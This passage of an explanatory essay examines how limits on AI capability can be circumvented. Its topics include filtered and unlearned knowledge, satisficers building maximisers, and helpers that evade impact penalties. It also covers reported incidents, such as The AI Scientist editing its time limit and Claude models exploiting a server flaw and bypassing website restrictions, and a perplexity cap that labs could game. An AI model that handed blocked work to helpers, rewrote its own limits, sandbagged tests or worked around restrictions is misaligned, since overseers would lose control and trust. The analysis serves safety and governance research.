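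This gap persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect the harder part to be obtaining good text on the subject, which would take money and expertise.

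Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases but keeps the rest of the document. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models, so more general training was a very poor substitute for the missing medical text.

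Medical text itself is a very good substitute. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much of it a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. It also tested unlearning on top of filtering, and a new method that takes one step every fifty steps throughout training to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

| Model size | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, subject suppressed during training |
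|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, although it had trained on about 20 billion. The filtered biology models withstood 300 million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues tested them on specialist facts, whereas this test measured how well the model predicted medical articles. A model can get much better at predicting such articles by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning medicine. The rate of substitution therefore depends on what counts as recovery, as well as on which resource is unrestricted.

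### What filtering leaves in place

Filtered models can still use the missing knowledge when it is given to them. They also did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer, so a search tool or another model could supply what filtering left out. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, made the filtered models much worse at using such passages. The two methods work better together because filtering prevents the model from storing facts and circuit breaking interferes with their use.

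A model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage when a company controls access to the model, because the company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. If anyone can find the information by searching, a model that has to look it up may add little to what people could already do.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn precise facts only from the small share of documents that contain them, but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere. Planning and deception are probably more like rudeness, because novels, news reports and histories are full of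 both. A developer could hardly remove all that text and still have a useful model.

### Suppressed or absent

Researchers distinguish suppressed capabilities from absent ones in different ways. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt or password can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if not. By this test, unlearning generally counts as erasure, even though a little further training can restore some of the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for knowledge that can't be recovered even with full access to the weights, and describes achieving this as an unsolved problem.

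The weaker standard may be enough for a company that never releases its weights and never trains the model again, but companies often train a model further for ordinary purposes. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, training on unrelated encyclopaedia text made circuit breaking ineffective but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subject. Restoring an absent capability requires information from outside the model, whereas a suppressed one can return without that information and without anyone intending it.

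Relearning speed is the best available evidence of whether a model lacks knowledge or only hides it, but it is easy to misread. The model that Glarou and Jaggi trained against medicine needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as the model whose developers had only filtered the documents, even though it had already seen more medical text. Slow relearning therefore shows that a capability is hard to restore, which may be enough for a safety measure, but it doesn't show that the model never learned anything about the subject. Fast relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was hidden, either, because a model that knows a lot of biology should learn medicine quickly.

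Lee and colleagues solved this problem by using an English-only model to measure how fast a network learns Korean when it has never seen any. A developer of a frontier model would have to pay for a second full training run to make the same comparison. Without that comparison, the strongest evidence that a capability is absent is a record of what went into the training data, which is only as reliable as the filter used to exclude material.

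## Limits on agents that can delegate work or change the limit

Unlike a pruned network, an agent that can write code and start other programs can make up for a limit by handing the blocked work to a helper without the limit, or by changing the limit itself. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its goals. The best-known argument about this concerns an agent whose goals look unusually modest.

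### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

A maximiser always looks for the best action, whereas a satisficer accepts any that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong's example is an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, the expected number is 9 and it stops. This sounds safer than an agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that it may not be:

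1. Let U be whatever the agent values. The expected amount of U is at least as high with a maximiser of U in the world as with an otherwise identical satisficer, because the satisficer sometimes makes a worse decision.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan.
3. If the plan is complicated and the change is simple, as it might be for an agent that can rewrite itself, the change is the easier way.

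Armstrong concludes that people should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximisers unless developers find a way to ban every version of this move. Several readers pointed out that a satisficer could also build a separate maximiser, which might keep going after the satisficer reaches its target.

The first step is nearly true by definition if the two agents have the same knowledge and abilities. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. That exception could matter in practice, since people would probably resist a system they believed was a maximiser.

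The second step supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. The satisficer would accept a plan to build a maximiser, but it has no preference between that plan and any other that reaches the target. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties or which plan it considers first. Suppose it picks at random among acceptable plans, and one in a thousand involves building a maximiser. The risk that it builds one is 0.1% for a single decision but 63% over a thousand. Having the agent consider ordinary plans first would reduce the risk, as long as those plans reach the target.

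The third step depends on the agent's situation. Writing a maximiser from scratch is much harder than making ten paperclips, but starting an existing powerful system might take one command.

### When being a satisficer is not enough

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She knows that, as a satisficer, she will accept the 9.

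| | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally stays a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Sally becomes a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Only the change meets her target. Other readers replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser already. One reader thought it would still be closer to a satisficer, since it could apply its usual tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies met the target.

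Another objection is to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. Under it, a satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that counts no paperclips beyond the ninth would reject this gamble and make nine. A paperclip maximiser would take the gamble, so it would be a poor helper for this agent. The objection succeeds, but Armstrong classes the agent as a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and expects it to count its paperclips obsessively to make sure it has all nine.

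In 2017, Armstrong described agents that generally don't turn into maximisers. They care about the expected amount of U but don't always want more of it. For example, an agent might want the expected number of paperclips to be as close to 9 as possible. If it replaced itself with a paperclip maximiser, the maximiser would overshoot that target. It also couldn't replace itself with a maximiser of something else that behaved the same way. Given a choice between 8 paperclips, 10 paperclips and a coin toss between the two, the agent prefers the toss, but no maximiser of expected utility prefers a toss to both of its outcomes.

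So not every non-maximiser becomes a maximiser, but this agent could still build one. For instance, it could build a machine that has a one-in-a-billion chance of making 9 billion paperclips and otherwise does nothing, which makes the expected number exactly 9.

### A ten-step planner and its helper

The same reasoning applies to a cap on planning depth. Suppose a planner compares sequences of ten steps and has no value function for the last state. Working alone, it earns 1 per step, or 10 in total. It can instead spend the first few steps setting up a helper, earning nothing during those steps, and let the helper work for the rest.

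| Steps needed to set up the helper | Total if the helper earns 2 per step | Total if the helper earns 5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 45 |
| 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 |

The planner starts the helper whenever the total is above 10. It will therefore start a helper that earns 2 per step if setup takes at most four steps, and one that earns 5 per step if setup takes at most seven. The cap blocks some delegation, but it blocks less as helpers become more capable or quicker to set up. A value function weakens the cap further because it can give a high estimate for a state in which the helper is only half finished.

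The planner only has to predict that helpers usually complete the work they are given, which it can learn from experience. It doesn't need to foresee how a helper will do the work, and the helper's plan might run for thousands of steps, far more than the planner could work out. Delegation may well be the nearest unblocked strategy for such an agent.

A short horizon has the same gap and another problem. Nothing after step N affects the choices of Holtman's agent, so if it started a helper that was useful by then, it would have no reason to give the helper an end date. If adding an off switch took even one step of work, the agent would leave it out.

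### Helpers and impact penalties

Some proposals limit an agent's effect on the world instead of its planning. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the problem that an agent with a faulty reward function may change its environment in large and irreversible ways. They penalise each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

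penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Gaining a lot of money or computing power would improve the agent's prospects on many goals, so the penalty would be large.

The formula measures the power of one agent. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains how a helper gets around this, using a robot on a grid. The robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button, which stands for the other goals. The robot can escape the penalty as follows:

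1. It assembles a second robot without legs and programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants done.
2. It adds the legs and switches the second robot on. The first robot could still reach the red button as fast as before, so there is no penalty.
3. It does nothing from then on. The penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

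Developers can close part of this gap by comparing the current situation with one in which the agent had never acted. The helper then has to avoid changing how well the first robot could do on the other goals. If the penalty covers only gains in power, the helper can still go to places where the first robot would incur a penalty, as long as the first robot can't order it to the red button. The first robot has to give up some control because a helper that obeyed every order would count as part of the first robot's power. If the penalty covers only losses of power, using a helper doesn't avoid it. For example, a robot that gave away its only legs would incur a penalty unless it could still command the robot that received them.

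Armstrong also found that the agent can reduce the penalty without a helper by restricting its own options, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. If the robot disables its own ability to turn, for example, it can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer step onto the button.

The obvious fix is to count the helper's power as well, but that requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong compares a robot whose program takes it past the red button with a boulder that rolls past it. The robot's program keeps it from turning towards the button, as the boulder's momentum does, and it is hard to say why only one of them should count as a helper. A reader added that the formula doesn't distinguish helpers from people. Without the comparison with inaction, the agent would have a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at the other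 goals.

These results come from small grids with one or two buttons. If the penalty covered many goals, the helper would have to keep the first agent's prospects steady on all of them, and another reader doubted that this would leave the helper much freedom. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage it, since a human could in the small examples, and notes that the helper only has to reduce the penalty, not remove it.

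### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own decision rule can, in effect, delegate its work to a successor that replaces it. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this option does not harm a perfectly rational agent, which would never choose a worse successor. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied how the option affects imperfectly rational agents.

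They first consider an agent whose decisions can be slightly worse than optimal, so that it loses at most ε of the total discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and γ is the discount factor. A loss of size δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ at the start. The agent may therefore accept a change to itself that causes this loss later, as long as γ^(t−1)·δ is no more than ε. Solving for δ gives the largest possible loss at step t:

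loss ≤ min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The second term is all the reward that was available. The first grows exponentially with time, and Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come close to the bound. If ε is 1% of the maximum reward, the possible loss becomes total after the following number of steps:

| γ | Maximum reward | ε | Step at which the agent could be losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
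| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 4,604 |

An agent that discounts the future more heavily can deteriorate sooner. It never loses more than ε by its own discounted measure, so the deterioration matters only to people who give the distant future more weight than the agent does. People may well do so, because developers often introduce discounting just to make the computation manageable.

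Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. These agents will not make a change that looks worse by their own standards, so the ability to rewrite themselves does not increase their maximum loss. The loss also doesn't grow over time. For example, if an agent's reward function is wrong by at most ε per step, the loss never exceeds 2ε/(1−γ).

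An agent with a capped search could drift, because the cap makes its decisions imperfect. Impatience alone does not cause drift, which supports the earlier point that a short-sighted agent has no reason of its own to become long-sighted. However, the theorem assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, so it does not cover a horizon that cuts off after N steps and moves forward with the agent.

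The decay is a worst case and doesn't measure how likely an agent is to deteriorate. The model also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that people can't correct it. "Loss" is measured against the original goal, so a successor that does badly at that goal could be very good at something else. A test of the first version's abilities therefore doesn't guarantee anything about later versions.

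### A time limit and some website restrictions

Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist uses language models to propose an idea in machine learning, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper. The developers limited how long an experiment could run. The paper *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until someone stopped it by hand.

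Raising the time limit let the agent compensate with a small edit and no other resource, whereas making the experiment faster would have meant doing more with the permitted time.

It is less clear whether the system was trying to escape a restriction. A programmer who read the released code found no instruction against changing the limit. The limit seems to have been part of the experiment file that the system was supposed to edit. Another reader compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a time limit to make a failing test pass. Such a misunderstanding still defeats the limit, but clearer instructions might prevent it.

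In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In several of them, a system broke a constraint that its developers had thought secure. The researchers chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often AI systems break such constraints.

A more recent set of events involved restrictions that other organisations had put in place. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour by its Claude models:

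- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year.

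Only some of this is compensation in the sense used here. A model that reaches the data by another route has recovered what the restriction took away. But IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, which did not compensate for any limit.

### Budgets that agents leave unused

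Agents often leave some of their allowed resources unused, which is evidence that they don't generally seek as many as they can get. In June 2026, researchers published experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn the tastes of a hidden judge of poems. The agent could buy the judge's scores from a fixed budget and decide when to stop. With larger budgets, the agents bought more scores but used a smaller share of the budget.

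The researchers then tried to make the agents use more of a budget of 10,000 scores. In one version, they told the agent to work harder each time it submitted its result. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually said it had run out of useful ideas or could not improve its result. On average, more than half the budget was left in these runs. In another version, the researchers told the agents that the final evaluation would start only once they had used 95% of the budget. The agents used that much, but partly by requesting many scores for work they had already tested.

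This is consistent with a satisficer that stops when it considers the job done. It is also consistent with the incidents at Anthropic, because an agent may ignore a budget it doesn't think it needs and still work around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

However, the restraint was not very stable. Replacing the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that received a summary of the earlier work increased both budget use and the final score. Combined with general advice and a statement that the task was learnable, this roughly doubled performance. With a budget of 1,000, the statement alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412.

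With a budget of 1,000 scores, most agents already used nearly all of it, so the limit did constrain them. Frequent fresh starts, or regular shortening of the agent's working memory, still improved the results. With these changes, the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of scores, which suggests that extra thinking made up for scarce information. The agents did this extra thinking only after the researchers changed the set-up. A developer who measures how much of a budget an agent uses in one set-up may therefore learn little about what the same model would do in another.

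### Putting the limit outside the agent's reach

A chess program has no move that lifts its search cap. A developer can put a capable agent in the same position by having a separate program enforce the limit. In the released version of The AI Scientist, the time limit appears to be in a program that the system can't edit. The system might still get better results with more time, but it can no longer get more time by changing its experiment. In its announcement, *The AI Scientist*, Sakana AI also recommends running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what its code can affect.

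An outside limit can still fail if it applies to each agent separately. Suppose an agent can start nine helpers, each of those can start nine more, and every agent may use 1,000 units of computing power. The 91 agents can then use 91,000 units together. If they all have to share the first agent's 1,000 units, helpers can divide the work but can't increase the total computing power.

A limit on planning depth is harder to pool across agents. Suppose a planner and its helpers may each look ahead ten steps. If each of the planner's steps is an assignment for a helper that plans ten steps of its own, together they can plan a hundred steps ahead. A third layer would make it a thousand, even though every agent obeys the cap. To prevent this, the developer would have to ban helpers or add up the steps along the whole chain of assignments.

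A developer can limit access to the outside world without deciding whether a helper counts as part of the agent, by controlling what leaves the environment regardless of who or what sends it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents with real websites. A helper started inside such an environment has no web access either.

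The boundary has to be sound, though. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent evaluations in Anthropic's sandbox found no model that had broken through the boundary, but did find models that had made use of mistakes in how people set it up. A boundary also doesn't limit helpers outside it, so an agent that can contact a person or an online service can have them do the work. An evaluation often doesn't need this contact, but an agent that books travel or deals with customers does.

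## Capping one measure of AI development: the perplexity proposal of 2026

An AI company that agrees to limit its models resembles an agent that can work around a restriction. It wants capable models, and its staff know what the limit covers and can put more effort into whatever it leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies jointly limit their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the debate that followed, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both published figures that can be used to estimate how much a company could improve its models by other means while their perplexity stayed the same.

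### What perplexity measures

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good answers and completed tasks. The proposal concerns the perplexity of the base model, the model that pretraining produces.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss. Raising e to this power gives a perplexity of 2.24, so the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.24 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity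 of 0. Because a lower loss means better prediction, a cap on capability sets a minimum loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has tested it on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, and the typical probability is a geometric mean.

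| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but they are averages over many tokens that any good model predicts easily, such as closing brackets and repeated names. A small improvement in the average can therefore come from a large improvement on the few tokens that require understanding.

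### The proposed limits

Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. It would keep working even if AI systems took over much of the research. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68 and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to recognise more often that they are in a test or in training.

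Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal's central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki left the first limit and its milestone to a future industry standard.

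Loss could reach the range soon. In an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Going from 0.76 to the range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. But the new rate comes from less than a year of models, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the acceleration could partly be an artefact of the measurement.

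OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they want these limits because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had really hurt its competitive position.

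Altman and Brockman want to limit what AI can do compared with people. Perplexity measures one stage of AI development, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its finished models continued to pull ahead of people.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure anything the model learns in reinforcement learning.

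Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an internal Anthropic index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the figures. The last column adds scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose public index combines many benchmarks and provides a check from outside Anthropic.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
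|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, so under a limit on perplexity, developers could still let models reason for longer unless they also agreed on a reasoning budget.

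GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a company would have needed to reduce loss by about 0.043, more than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, to get o1's 15.5-point gain from pretraining. This is a rough estimate based on a single pair of models that may differ in other ways, but it suggests that post-training can make up for a substantial amount of pretraining.

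It also means that a limit on loss can block the less capable of two models. A minimum loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by both indexes. The mismatch between loss and capability is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

The effect is even larger over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's loss, it apparently could still have made most of this progress. However, pretraining may have improved more than the loss figures show, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens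 during that period and may not have corrected for this.

### What companies would do instead

Kaplan expects that if companies could no longer lower their loss, they would scale up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to behave in ways its developers don't want if they make mistakes in the tasks or rewards. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

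If companies made up for the limit with more reinforcement learning, the limit could be harmful and not just ineffective, because their models could be as capable as before but more likely to hack their rewards. How likely this is depends on how much reinforcement learning companies would have done anyway. They already had strong reasons to do more of it, as o1 and o3 show, so a limit on pretraining would add to an existing trend. Leaving pretraining unlimited also has risks, since Pachocki expects a lower loss to make models harder to audit.

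Fisheries regulators encountered the same kind of substitution decades ago. Many of them limited fishing inputs, such as engine power or hull size, instead of the catch. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004) studied such controls in an Australian prawn fishery and found that boat owners responded by using more of the unrestricted inputs. An AI company has at least as many unrestricted inputs as a boat owner, including better tasks for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools.

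### How much a limit might slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly models have improved without a change in loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The method had three steps:

1. Measure the base models' losses on text from after their training, corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens.
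2. Fit a formula that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch's index from the loss of its base model and its release date.
3. Compare the improvement over time at a fixed loss with the improvement of the best open models over the same period.

At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Over two years, scores would have risen by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and gives a range of 35% to 75% for the speed that would remain. Ivanov adds that halving it may be better than nothing, or even the right amount.

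It is hard to know whether this estimate would hold under an actual limit. None of the developers in the sample faced one, so they were dividing their effort between pretraining and post-training. If they had to stop improving their pretraining, they could move staff and computing power to post-training, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up. But post-training may need better base models to build on, in which case progress would slow once developers had made most of the improvements possible with existing ones. Improvement rates from a period when both inputs were growing can't show whether pretraining is an essential resource in the two-input model.

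Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this question for the outcome that worries them most, AI that speeds up AI research beyond human control. They find it plausible that companies could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing base models through post-training alone. That system could then most likely build even more capable ones within the limit. If they are right, the limit would still slow average progress for a while but would not prevent the development it was mainly meant to prevent.

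### Different tokens, different numbers

A common limit works only if perplexity scores are comparable across companies. Davidmanheim objected on the day of Pachocki's post that they are not, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Using more tokens per word makes each token shorter and easier to predict.

Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250.

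| | Fewer, longer tokens | More, shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 900 | 900 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Loss per character | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would block only the second model, although both predict the text equally well. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The bottom row supports the second point, and Ivanov's study used a correction of this kind. Davidmanheim accepted that the phrase "and other measurements" left room for such a correction, but thought that people proposing a rule in good faith should not leave others to explain how to make it fair.

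Even with a correction for tokens, each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues consider this easy to fix, because a third party could assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the test set out of every company's training data and would need access to base models that the companies normally keep private.

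Critics have also objected to using code as test material. Recent models train on more code, so they might look like better predictors in general when they are mainly better at code. Ivanov tested this by measuring loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The type of data made little difference to the estimate, at least for open models.

### Making the number look worse

A limit on loss gives companies a reason to make a model appear to predict text badly. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would assign it a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained one. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but there are less obvious methods.

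For example, a developer could make a model less confident without changing how it ranks tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, its loss on that token is 0.22. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the loss to 0.51, although the model still ranks the right token first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Kaplan likewise argues that a company could raise a model's measured loss by adjusting its training, while barely harming the finished model.

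An auditor could easily reverse the change in confidence. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. But they think it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either could raise the loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

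A company can evade a perplexity limit by disguising a good base model as a worse one, which gives up nothing. It can also comply with the limit by accepting worse pretraining, then make up for it with more reinforcement learning. Auditors can catch the disguise by measuring perplexity more carefully, but this won't show what reinforcement learning has added.

### Limits on training compute

Governments have already used a simpler measure, the number of operations used to train a model. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models above such a threshold are subject to certain rules but aren't forbidden, and a developer can stay below it by using computing power more efficiently.

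Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much more efficient pretraining became between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from each year, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the same performance took about 44 times less computing power in 2025 than in 2019. A fixed threshold on computing power would therefore have become about 44 times looser in effect over those six years, though the gains for very large models may be different.

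Companies may already be well below the threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier.

A limit on perplexity would cover these efficiency gains, because better data and architectures lower perplexity even when they take little computing power. For this reason, one METR employee, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power. But Osogami (2025) points out that training-compute thresholds miss capability that a model gains during use, and a perplexity limit would miss it too.

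| Way to improve a model | Limit on training compute | Limit on base-model loss | Limit on the finished model's test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Better data or architecture | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| More reinforcement learning | Covered if the rule counts it | Not covered | Covered |
| Longer reasoning or better tools in use | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the tests allow them |

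Test scores are the broadest measure, and Kaplan wants companies to track overall capability after training as well as loss. Kaplan also proposes measuring how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. But a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests as their loss falls. Like the tests of silent reasoning, these tests can only be run once training is finished.

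### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A company that obeys a limit on loss can keep researching better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the industry relaxed the limit or the company broke it, the company could quickly return close to the original trend. Competitors could also steal the methods and use them at once. The limit would then only have delayed the capability. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies should therefore limit AI research as well as the resulting models, preferably by capping the computing power they use.

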